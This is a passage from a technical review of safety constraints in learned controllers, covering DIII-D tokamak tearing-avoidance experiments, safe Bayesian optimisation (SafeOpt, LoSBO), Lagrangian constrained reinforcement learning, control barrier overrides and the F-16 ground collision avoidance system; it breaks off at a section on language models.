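The most cautious controller was the only one of the three to lose a plasma to tearing. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds' warning of the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at the minimum operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this minimum, so the controller had not learned to avoid situations that called for less power.

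Seo and colleagues conclude that stable operation needs an optimal threshold. One discharge at each setting is not enough to show that 0.5 is safer than 0.2, especially since 0.7 also succeeded. The failure is better evidence that designers should train a controller under every constraint it will meet in use.

Across the session, every discharge before the controller took over disrupted except the low-pressure one. Afterwards, only discharges 193277 and 193282 disrupted. This comparison somewhat favours the controller, because the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the controller was due to start. The disruption of 193282 doesn't count against the controller in the same way. When the current control failed, tearability briefly rose above the threshold and the controller brought it down again, but the plasma later disrupted for lack of current.

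A larger test used 1,000 plasma states from the DIII-D database. The controller lowered tearability in 98.6 per cent of the unstable states and raised the pressure in 90.7 per cent of the stable ones. The network that supplied the rewards in training also produced these figures, so they show that the controller had learned its task but are weak evidence of how a real plasma would respond.

The advantage of predicting the effect of each setting is clearest when higher pressure lowers risk instead of raising it. Seo and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that raised or lowered beam power according to the current risk. In some states, more beam power reduces tearability, so a rule that always cuts power in response to danger could make the plasma less stable.

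### Steering microwaves before the plasma tears

A follow-up experiment on DIII-D used a different predictor and a different remedy. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained their predictor on 6,050 discharges, 1,476 of which developed tearing. They estimated the probability of tearing within a chosen time using survival regression, a method medical researchers use to predict how long patients will live. Given one case that ended in tearing and one that did not, the predictor ranked the first as riskier about 85 per cent of the time. At a typical alarm threshold, it warned of most tearing events more than 500 milliseconds ahead.

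When the predicted risk rose, the control system aimed microwaves at the surface where tearing was likely to start, driving a current there that helps to stabilise the plasma. At other times, it used them to drive current over a broader region, which the experiment needed for good performance. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first microwave source changed its aim when the risk passed 10 per cent, the second at 20 per cent, and so on. A slightly wrong risk estimate therefore redirects one source too early or too late, whereas the reward in the earlier experiment changes abruptly at a single threshold.

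The session had 11 discharges. In the reference discharge, tearing began at 2.7 seconds, 400 to 500 milliseconds after the predictor's alarm. In three later discharges under the same unstable conditions, active steering prevented it. Farre-Kaga and colleagues count the predictor as right in nine of the 11 discharges (82 per cent). Both failures occurred at a lower plasma current, where another kind of instability set off the tearing. The predictor could not detect that instability because the researchers had left out the magnetic signals that reveal it. They had used such signals to label the training data and didn't want the predictor to rely on them.

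Three successes are encouraging, but they are consistent with a high failure rate. If steering failed in 63 per cent of such discharges, there would be a one in 20 chance of three successes in a row. The suppression may also have been incomplete. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) applies a new signal-processing method to two discharges from the session. In the reference discharge, it finds activity in the plasma's core 0.7 seconds before the tearing began, which supports the idea that early warning is possible. In one of the controlled discharges, it finds renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after the microwaves had suppressed the instability.

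A warning is useful only if the machine can act on it in time. Farre-Kaga and colleagues designed their experiment around a response time of about 200 milliseconds. In a separate test on DIII-D, the mirrors that aim the microwaves needed about half a second to reach new positions (Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues, 2025, *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D*). The time available therefore depends on where the mirrors are already pointing.

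The control system limits every command to a fixed range, and if a sensor or model reports an error, the controllers that depend on it send no command. This protects the machine from bad instructions, but *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* warns that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, because a plasma close to tearing may need a correction just when the data fail. One proposed improvement is a planned shutdown sequence for such cases.

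### What a reactor would add

None of these experiments tested a controller for as long as a reactor would need it. The ITER scenario calls for more than 300 seconds of operation, whereas the DIII-D discharges lasted a few seconds. If a controlled plasma had a 0.1 per cent chance of disrupting in each second, three five-second discharges would all succeed 98.5 per cent of the time, but about 26 per cent of 300-second runs would end in a disruption. The existing tests are far too short to detect a risk of that size.

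Training data are another difficulty. The second predictor learned from nearly 1,500 discharges with tearing, but ITER cannot safely produce anywhere near that many. Its operators would have to rely largely on simulations or other machines, and work with different sensors and controls. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from DIII-D on how such transfers can go. They trained controllers for the plasma's shape in simulation and used them on the real machine without further tuning. One controller, trained on a weakly heated plasma, kept a strongly heated one under control, but with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. Controlling shape differs from avoiding tearing, however, and a few centimetres of error may matter much less than a missed warning.

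Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list seven tokamaks on which researchers have used reinforcement learning to control the plasma's magnetic configuration or other properties. They cite only DIII-D for its use in avoiding instabilities. Their own controller, tested in simulation, starts up a plasma and brings it to a target state. It held the plasma to the end in 58 per cent of 1,024 scenarios, but in only 28 per cent of those with the highest target currents. Some of those targets may be physically impossible.

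An alternative is to calculate the limit during the discharge. Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues sped up a physics program enough to estimate stability against ideal instabilities on DIII-D in 100 milliseconds. The estimate does not cover tearing, which, unlike ideal instabilities, depends on the plasma's electrical resistance. It is also extremely sensitive to the estimated shape of the magnetic field, so the calculated limit still needs a margin for measurement error.

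Scientists may use better prediction to run reactors closer to the limit rather than to widen the margin, as nuclear operators did with better flow meters. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) lists among the benefits that scientists could try operating conditions they had considered too risky.

### Searching without leaving the safe region

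Tuning a drone is easier in one respect, because the engineer can land it, change a setting and repeat the same manoeuvre. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far. For every possible setting, the model estimates performance and gives a standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

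Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tries distant settings because they are the most informative, but some may be dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which tries only settings whose performance should stay above a minimum acceptable score. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast performance can change between neighbouring settings.

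For example, suppose the score must stay above 0 and can change by at most 10 for each unit of a setting called the gain. A gain of 0.40 is known to be safe. After a trial there, the model estimates a score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a confidence width of two standard deviations, the lower bound is 2.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. The gain would have to change by at least 0.14 for the score to fall from 1.4 to 0, so SafeOpt adds every gain between 0.26 and 0.54 to the safe set.

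Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies the settings that might be best and those that might enlarge the set if they performed well. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain performance, updates the model and repeats. If a trial at 0.54 gives an estimate of 3.0 with the same standard deviation, the new lower bound is 2.4 and the safe set extends to 0.78.

The confidence width controls how fast the search expands. With a width of 4, the first lower bound would be 0.8 and the safe set would reach only 0.48. With a width of 7, the lower bound would be −0.1, so the trial would not certify any new setting.

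### The guarantee and its price

Sui and colleagues proved that, with at least a chosen probability such as 99 per cent, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and, after enough trials, finds one almost as good as the best it can reach safely. The probability applies to the whole search, so the safety guarantee is a chance constraint on ever crossing the limit. If an unsafe region separates the starting point from a better setting, SafeOpt may never reach that setting.

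The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, the Lipschitz constant is correct and the measurement noise is bounded. It also requires a known upper limit on the norm of the performance function. The norm is a single number that is larger when performance varies more sharply or irregularly than the model expects. If w is the confidence width, the theorem uses

w² = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where B is an upper limit on the square of the norm, t is the number of the trial, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the function.

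With B = 100, γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this formula gives a width of about 172 standard deviations on the first trial. In the gain example, the lower bound would be around −50, so the search could not begin. Users therefore have a strong reason to pick a smaller width.

### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small commercial four-rotor drone. The controller had two gains, one for errors in position and one for speed. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm scored the following five seconds by tracking error and control effort.

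The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from a stable but poor controller. The minimum score had to be slightly lower than the starting controller's, because otherwise the algorithm could not have classified any neighbouring setting as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant because they regarded it as one more number to tune, and instead treated a setting as safe if its own lower bound was above the minimum. They set the confidence width to 2.

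The algorithm found a smoother, faster controller in 30 flights without trying any setting that fell below the minimum score. An ordinary Bayesian search would have started with a pair of gains that made the drone unstable. The method succeeded on hardware, but the test covered only one drone and two gains. The minimum score marked acceptable performance, so falling slightly below it would not necessarily have caused a crash.

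An aggressive controller may perform well, tracking its path closely on average, but still overshoot and hit something. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to several safety measures separate from the objective, such as the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle. Each measure has its own model and lower bound, and the algorithm tries a setting only if every lower bound meets its limit.

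### The rule of thumb

The drone experiment's confidence width of 2 did not come from the theorem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of sets the width by a rule of thumb, using values such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. A user could in principle adjust the width until violations stop, but SafeOpt is meant for problems in which even one violation is unacceptable.

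To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. The table shows how often a run tried an unsafe setting, how often it could not start, and how far the final setting's score had moved from the safety limit towards the best possible score.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Could not start | Final performance |
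|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Calculated width, norm taken as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Calculated width, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Calculated width, norm taken as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The rule of thumb failed in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function and in about 4 per cent of runs on average. Both rates are too high for a method meant to avoid harm, but failures are rare enough on average that users could have good experiences with it. If the drone problem resembled these functions, a single search would stay safe about 96 times in 100.

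The calculated widths in the table come from a newer formula, much less extreme than the original. With the correct norm, this formula restored the guarantee and produced no violations, though nearly a third of the runs could not start. However, nobody knows the norm of a real performance function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no practical way to derive an upper limit on it from what an engineer would know. Guessing too low brings back the violations, and guessing too high can prevent the search from starting.

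The model's other settings also matter. In one test, the algorithm had the correct norm but assumed that performance varied over distances four times as long as the true ones. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because the worst function must be at least as bad as the average, but either is far above the permitted 1 per cent.

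### A guarantee from a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO, the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the statistical model out of the safety decision. If a trial at x gives a measurement y, the noise never exceeds E, and performance changes by at most L per unit of distance, then another setting x′ is safe whenever

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ the safe minimum.

The proof is that the true score at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L times the distance between x and x′. In the gain example, with a measurement of 2.0 and noise of at most 0.5, the true score is at least 1.5, so every gain within 0.15 of the measured one is safe. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so the user is free to tune the confidence width.

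This makes the safe set a robust solution, because it holds for every function and noise value within the stated limits. LoSBO loses the proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting, although it performed slightly better than the alternatives in the experiments.

The remaining weak point is L, the assumed maximum slope. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the artificial functions themselves and added 10 per cent, which no user with an unknown function could do. Estimating it from trials would not help, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer can understand and question a maximum slope much more easily than a norm. But if the true slope in the example were 20 instead of 10, the score at a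 gain of 0.55 could be as low as −1.5, well below the minimum.

### Learning from failures or assuming smoothness

LoSBO's hardest case is an abrupt drop in performance at the limit. L must then be so large that the safe set hardly grows, and if the drop is a true jump, no finite L is correct. A drone that starts to oscillate may score worse before it crashes, which gives the algorithm a gradual decline to detect. Pressure in a tokamak provides no such warning, since it can keep rising until the plasma tears. A safe search could use tearability in place of pressure, but it would then guarantee only that the predictor's score stays within the limit, which doesn't ensure that the plasma is stable.

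The tearing predictors avoid this problem by learning from past discharges that failed. DIII-D can withstand such failures, and its archive contains enough of them to train a network and estimate how often the network misses one. SafeOpt and LoSBO need no failures, but they assume that the same setting gives the same result each time, apart from noise. That assumption may not hold in a tokamak, where a beam power that is safe two seconds into a discharge may be unsafe at three.

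Although the two methods differ in theory, the evidence that each is safe comes from a small number of trials. With a width of 2, the drone search had no valid guarantee, so the evidence for its safety is 30 flights. For the plasma controllers, it is a few discharges. A designer who can tolerate failures in testing should run enough trials to measure how often they happen. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer has to rely on an assumption, such as a maximum slope, and should check it against physics or simulation before the first trial.

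## Learned controllers in simulation: penalties compared with hard overrides

The drone search in the previous section adjusted two numbers in 30 flights. A neural network controller has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers and may need a million or more training steps, so developers usually train it in simulation, where crossing a limit harms nobody. The controller must still respect the limit in real use. Developers can penalise harm during training and hope that the controller learns to avoid it, or they can add an override that checks each action and replaces the dangerous ones.

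### Reward within a budget

Reinforcement learning, which the insulin simulations also used, adjusts a policy π to increase the expected total reward

J(π) = average over runs of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area. The expected total cost, J_c(π), adds up in the same way, and the task is to

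maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. This is an expected-cost constraint, so it allows occasional runs far over budget.

### Why the price overshoots

Most algorithms for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price of one unit of cost, and work with the single expression

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

They adjust the policy to raise this expression and the price to lower it. The expression changes by −(J_c(π) − d) for each unit of λ, so a small step that lowers it is

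λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is the step size. The price rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. It stops at zero because a negative price would reward harm. AI developers use the same update to train language models.

Except that it can't fall below zero, the penalty weight equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is slow to respond. The weight becomes high only after the policy has exceeded its limit for some time, and it falls only after the policy has been too cautious for some time.

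The payoff 20x − x² from the first section shows the effect. Suppose x has a limit of 6, so the correct penalty weight λ is 8. In each round, training moves x halfway to the best setting at the current λ, which is 10 − λ/2, and λ changes by twice the current value of x − 6. The run starts with x = 6 and λ = 0. The last two columns show x under different rules for setting λ.

| Round | Price | Cost | Cost if the price changes by 0.25 times the excess | Cost if the price also includes twice the current excess |
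|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

The penalty weight passes 8 in round 3 but keeps rising because the cost is still above the budget of 6. By the time the weight peaks at 16.5, the cost is well below the budget. The weight then drops to zero, and the cost exceeds the budget again. The cost averages 6.3 over the ten rounds, close to the budget, but six of the ten policies exceed it. These swings would continue for as long as training did, so the safety of the final policy depends partly on the round when training stops.

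A smaller step size removes the swings, but the cost then stays over budget in every round. Adding a term for the current excess works better because the penalty weight responds at once, before the running sum builds up. PID control (proportional, integral and derivative) combines this term with the running sum and a third term for how fast the excess is changing, but someone has to choose the strength of all three.

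### Results on Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Safety-Gymnasium is a public collection of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for things like reaching a goal or running fast, and incur costs for entering hazards or exceeding a speed limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of setting the weight of the penalty on these costs, namely the plain update, PID, and active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the weight, and adjusts the weight to cancel the drift. It also lowers the target smoothly from the current cost to the limit, so that the weight doesn't have to close a large gap at once. The table shows how often the cost exceeded its limit during training, for four standard learning algorithms (PPO, TRPO, TD3 and DDPG) on two tasks.

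| Algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but the lowest of these was still 29 per cent, and in two rows it hardly helped. It also needs tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, setting one of its strength parameters to 0.01, 0.1 or 1 gave violation rates of 20, 33 and 70 per cent.

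Violations during simulated training do no harm in themselves, so violations by the trained policies matter more. On a swimming task, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing PID with ADRC reduced the final violation rate from 28 to 14 per cent with PPO and from 38 to 12 per cent with TRPO. That is a large improvement, but even 12 per cent would be far too high for a limit beyond which serious harm begins.

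*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) changes the policy's step instead of the rule that sets the penalty weight. If the cost is over budget by g, and the steepest change in the policy lowers it by s per unit, the shortest step back to the budget has length g/s. An excess of 10 needs a step of 2 if s is 5, but only 0.2 if s is 50. A fixed weight doesn't adjust for s, so it can correct too little where the cost changes slowly and too much where it changes quickly. In the policy's step, CSPO adds a term proportional to g/s² to the weight whenever the policy is over budget. The term is zero within the budget, so the best permitted policy stays the same.

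Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25. Its average cost at the end of training was within the budget on all nine. The plain update and PID each exceeded the budget on four tasks, by less than 1 in half of those cases. PID also lost a lot of reward on some tasks. In PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach targets, it earned 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the plain update and 23.8 for CSPO. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, PID earned 2,798 and CSPO earned 2,008, both within the budget.

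On the four navigation tasks, CSPO finished with average costs between 23.4 and 24.4. This was nearly the whole budget, as expected when a constraint is active, and the remaining margin applies only to the average cost. CSPO also depends on a good estimate of s. Belouadah and colleagues warn that this estimate may become noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly, which is likely when harm begins suddenly at a limit.

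### A price for each state

Because the budget applies to a total, a robot can pass through a few very dangerous states and make up for them elsewhere. One remedy is to give every state its own limit, and therefore its own penalty. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a second neural network has to supply the penalties. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes the swings worse. Raising the penalty for one hazardous state also raises it for similar states that are safe, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still needed.

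Their method trains the price network towards an explicit target,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the expected future violation starting from state x and ρ is a step size. It also adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the price catches up. Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it had the best overall combination of reward and cost among the eight methods compared. The learned prices also made physical sense: as the robot's speed increased, the high prices spread outwards from the obstacles, because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

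The proof that the prices converge assumes that the problem is convex, which it rarely is with neural networks. The experiments used a limit of 0.1 on F instead of zero, to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. A study of heating controllers shows another drawback of a zero limit.

### A budget of zero

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The controller had to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the temperature within a range around 22.5°C that narrowed when the family was at home. Leaving the range is only uncomfortable, but the mathematics is the same as for a safety limit.

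Some controllers received a fixed penalty for each degree outside the range. Others treated the range as a hard constraint, with a violation budget of zero and a multiplier capped at 100. The study also included model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house, as many insulin pumps do with a model of the body. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the range.

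| Controller | Price of discomfort | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional thermostat control | none | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control | fixed at 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard constraint | fixed at 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC learner | fixed at 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC learner, hard constraint | multiplier, up to 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC learner | fixed at 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
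| DDPG learner | fixed at 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG learner, hard constraint | multiplier, up to 100 | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG learner | fixed at 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

Every controller with a hard constraint left the comfort range, and the multiplier ended at its cap in all ten training runs. No policy could have met the constraint, because a simulated period can begin with the house too warm and the heat pump can't cool it. With a discomfort budget of zero, the excess J_c − d is therefore positive for every policy, and each update raises the multiplier until it reaches the cap. The "hard constraint" then becomes an ordinary penalty with a weight of 100, a number that the designers picked for other reasons.

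The learners with a multiplier even allowed more discomfort than those with a fixed penalty weight of 100. This may be partly because Liebeskind and colleagues chose the multiplier learners' training settings for the lowest energy use among those that caused no more discomfort than the thermostat, which is a loose requirement. A small positive limit on total discomfort would let the multiplier settle, but it would also permit some discomfort. A designer can detect the problem by watching the multiplier during training. If it rises to its cap and stays there, the constraint may be impossible to meet.

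### Predict, test, replace

An override doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, use one that works in three steps for systems such as a pole that must stay upright. The policy proposes an action and a length of time τ for which to hold it. The override first predicts the tilt at the end of that time:

predicted tilt = tilt + τ × (rate of tilting) + ½τ² × (acceleration under the proposed action).

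If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the override replaces the proposed action with one from a simple backup controller and holds that action for the shortest time allowed. Suppose the threshold is 9 degrees and the pole leans by 5 degrees, is tilting at 20 degrees per second and would accelerate at 40 degrees per second squared. Holding the proposed action for 0.2 seconds gives a prediction of 5 + 4 + 0.8 = 9.8 degrees, so the override would replace it. Holding it for 0.1 seconds gives 7.2 degrees, so the override would allow it.

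The backup must be able to recover from any state in which the override might activate it. Haroon and colleagues therefore set the override threshold below the tilt at which recovery would require more force than the motor can supply. In one of their systems, the threshold was only 1.9 degrees below that tilt. An insulin pump can't fully meet this requirement, because its backup action is to stop delivery, which doesn't undo earlier doses.

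A control barrier function makes the test gradual. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive in the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The override allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action and κ is a positive constant. If h is an aircraft's height above a floor and κ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may sink at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the floor, but at only 10 metres per second when it is 100 metres above. If the condition always holds, h can't fall faster than h(0)e^(−κt), so it never reaches zero. When the proposed action fails the test, the override usually picks the nearest action that passes, which changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible.

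The guarantee requires that some available action always passes. A better choice of h than height alone is height minus the height lost while pulling out of the dive. Height alone is unsuitable because an aircraft can't change its rate of descent instantly. The height lost is about v²/2a for a sinking speed v and an upward acceleration a, which is 125 metres at 100 metres per second and 40 metres per second squared.

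*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) shows what happens when a system can no longer stop in time. In its simulation, a body with momentum headed for a forbidden disc 1.60 units away. At a speed of 1.4, the body needed 0.82 units to stop, and the planner steered it around the disc. At 2.0, it needed 1.67 units, slightly more than it had, and it entered the disc even though avoiding the disc was the planner's highest priority.

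### An override and a multiplier on the same task

Haroon and colleagues compared a penalty with a hard override on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The controllers had to keep each system stable while updating their commands as rarely as possible, which saves computing and communication. The penalty version used the same prediction and threshold as the override version, but it applied a penalty weighted by a multiplier for breaking the threshold.

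With the multiplier, the average time between updates was 21 to 52 per cent shorter, and the rate of hard violations reached 35.4 per cent on the drone. These figures come from the best policy saved during training. The final policies were worse, with violation rates of 59 per cent on the drone and 43 per cent on the pendulum, where training runs differed enormously. The override had no hard violations.

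That zero is partly a matter of definition, because the override replaces every action that fails its test. Haroon and colleagues prove only that, in a simplified linear model, each backup action avoids increasing a combined measure of the system's deviation from balance as long as the motor has force to spare, though the tilt itself could still grow for a moment. The better evidence is that every test run finished safely, even when the true mass differed from the assumed one by 30 per cent. With a lighter cart and pole, the override replaced the controller's action at 14 per cent of the steps and the average time between updates fell by 37 per cent, so staying safe reduced performance.

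Training with the override also produced better policies. When Haroon and colleagues trained without it, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the cart. Training discouraged policies from relying on the override to correct their mistakes by subtracting 100 from the reward each time it acted.

The multiplier did much better on a harder task, controlling a drone moving in three dimensions. It had no hard violations and averaged about 0.31 seconds between updates, compared with 0.30 for the override. Haroon and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for this task, which had rarely needed correction on the simpler systems either. So the learning algorithm, as well as the multiplier, may have contributed to the failures on the first three systems.

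The override never had to act in the three-dimensional tests, where its backup was unsound and might have failed. In the linear model, holding each backup command for the minimum of 0.04 seconds lets some deviations grow by 19 per cent per update. Haroon and colleagues suggest faster updates or a redesigned backup to restore the guarantee. Tests in which an override never acts don't show that it can recover the system, so a designer should also test the backup on its own, starting from states near the threshold.

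### The F-16's ground collision system

Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), partly because hard turns can make a pilot faint or become disoriented. An override designed to prevent these crashes, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service on the F-16 in November 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

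*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) puts two of the system's requirements, "do no harm" and then "do not interfere", ahead of preventing a collision. Under the first, the recovery must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the system must stay off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt it. Under the second, the system must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or choose the level of protection.

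The order makes sense because the system is useful only if pilots leave it on. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls an intervention a nuisance if it is unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. To avoid nuisances, it requires the recovery to use the largest command allowed and the lowest point of the recovery to just touch the edge of a fixed buffer above the ground. The system acted too soon if a gentler recovery would have been enough or if the aircraft never reached the buffer.

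In a dive at 100 metres per second, pulling up at 40 metres per second squared takes roughly 125 metres, whereas pulling up half as hard takes 250. A system that used the gentler recovery would have to interrupt a pilot who was 200 metres above the buffer and still had time to recover without help. Acting at the last moment avoids this but deliberately leaves a narrow margin. In the same dive, a half-second delay would use up 50 metres, and so would a map that put a ridge 50 metres too low, which is why the requirements also cover the accuracy of the terrain data.

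The US Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These were real aircraft about to hit the ground, so the record is stronger evidence than any simulation. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act or was switched off. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes how engineers have since put control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental version of the jet. A barrier function limits the descent before the last moment, so its designers have to choose κ large enough that it doesn't become a nuisance to the pilot.

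Simulations by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues suggest why an explicit order of priority is useful when requirements conflict. A robot could reach its goal only by leaving a lane or by crossing a forbidden disc. When the planner gave both constraints the same weight, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs but crossed the disc every time. When the planner had to satisfy both constraints, the robot violated neither but never reached the goal. With the order "reach the goal, avoid the disc, stay in the lane", the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs, leaving the lane each time but never touching the disc. Weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 did equally well, but somebody had to find that ratio first, and at 10 to 1 the robot crossed the disc in some runs.

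### When the prediction is wrong

An override relies on an estimate of how close each state is to the limit and on a model of how the system will move. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues introduced errors into each separately. Their planner had to guide a simulated robot past a forbidden disc to a goal without leaving a square workspace. It discarded any plan it predicted would break a constraint. The table shows the closest the robot came to the goal, the disc and the workspace boundary. A negative distance means the robot crossed the relevant boundary.

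| What the planner used | Distance to goal | Distance to disc | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Exact distances | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Distances learned from the whole workspace | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Distances learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact distances, speed wrong by 80% | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

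When the estimated distances were poor, the planner treated safe areas as dangerous and stopped well short of the goal. When the model of motion was wrong, the planned path passed every test, and the tests were exact, but the robot didn't follow that path and broke a constraint in three of the five runs.

Errors in the estimated distance may not always lead to caution. The network trained on half the workspace happened to predict danger in the unfamiliar half, but another network might have predicted safety. Random noise could also have caused harm through the optimiser's curse, because the planner chose among 1,200 candidate plans at a time. Five runs in one simple world aren't enough to establish how often each kind of error is dangerous.

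A second experiment combined both kinds of error in a more realistic task, where a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. With exact information, the planner that prioritised the obstacle over the lane entered the forbidden area in 0.5 per cent of steps. When neural networks predicted both the motion and the violations from camera images, the figure rose to 10.4 per cent. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that safety-critical uses would need further guarantees.

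A designer can protect against a wrong model of motion by requiring each plan to be robust, meaning safe for every speed in a stated range. The override then has to step in earlier. For a pilot flying low on purpose, that would mean more of the interruptions that Auto GCAS was designed to avoid.

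## Language models trained to stay under an average limit on harm

The overrides in the previous section predict where a robot or an aircraft is heading. Nobody can similarly calculate what a reader will do with a language model's answer. Developers instead collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to imitate them, and use its scores as a proxy for harm. Many published methods then limit the average score.

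### Training on human preferences

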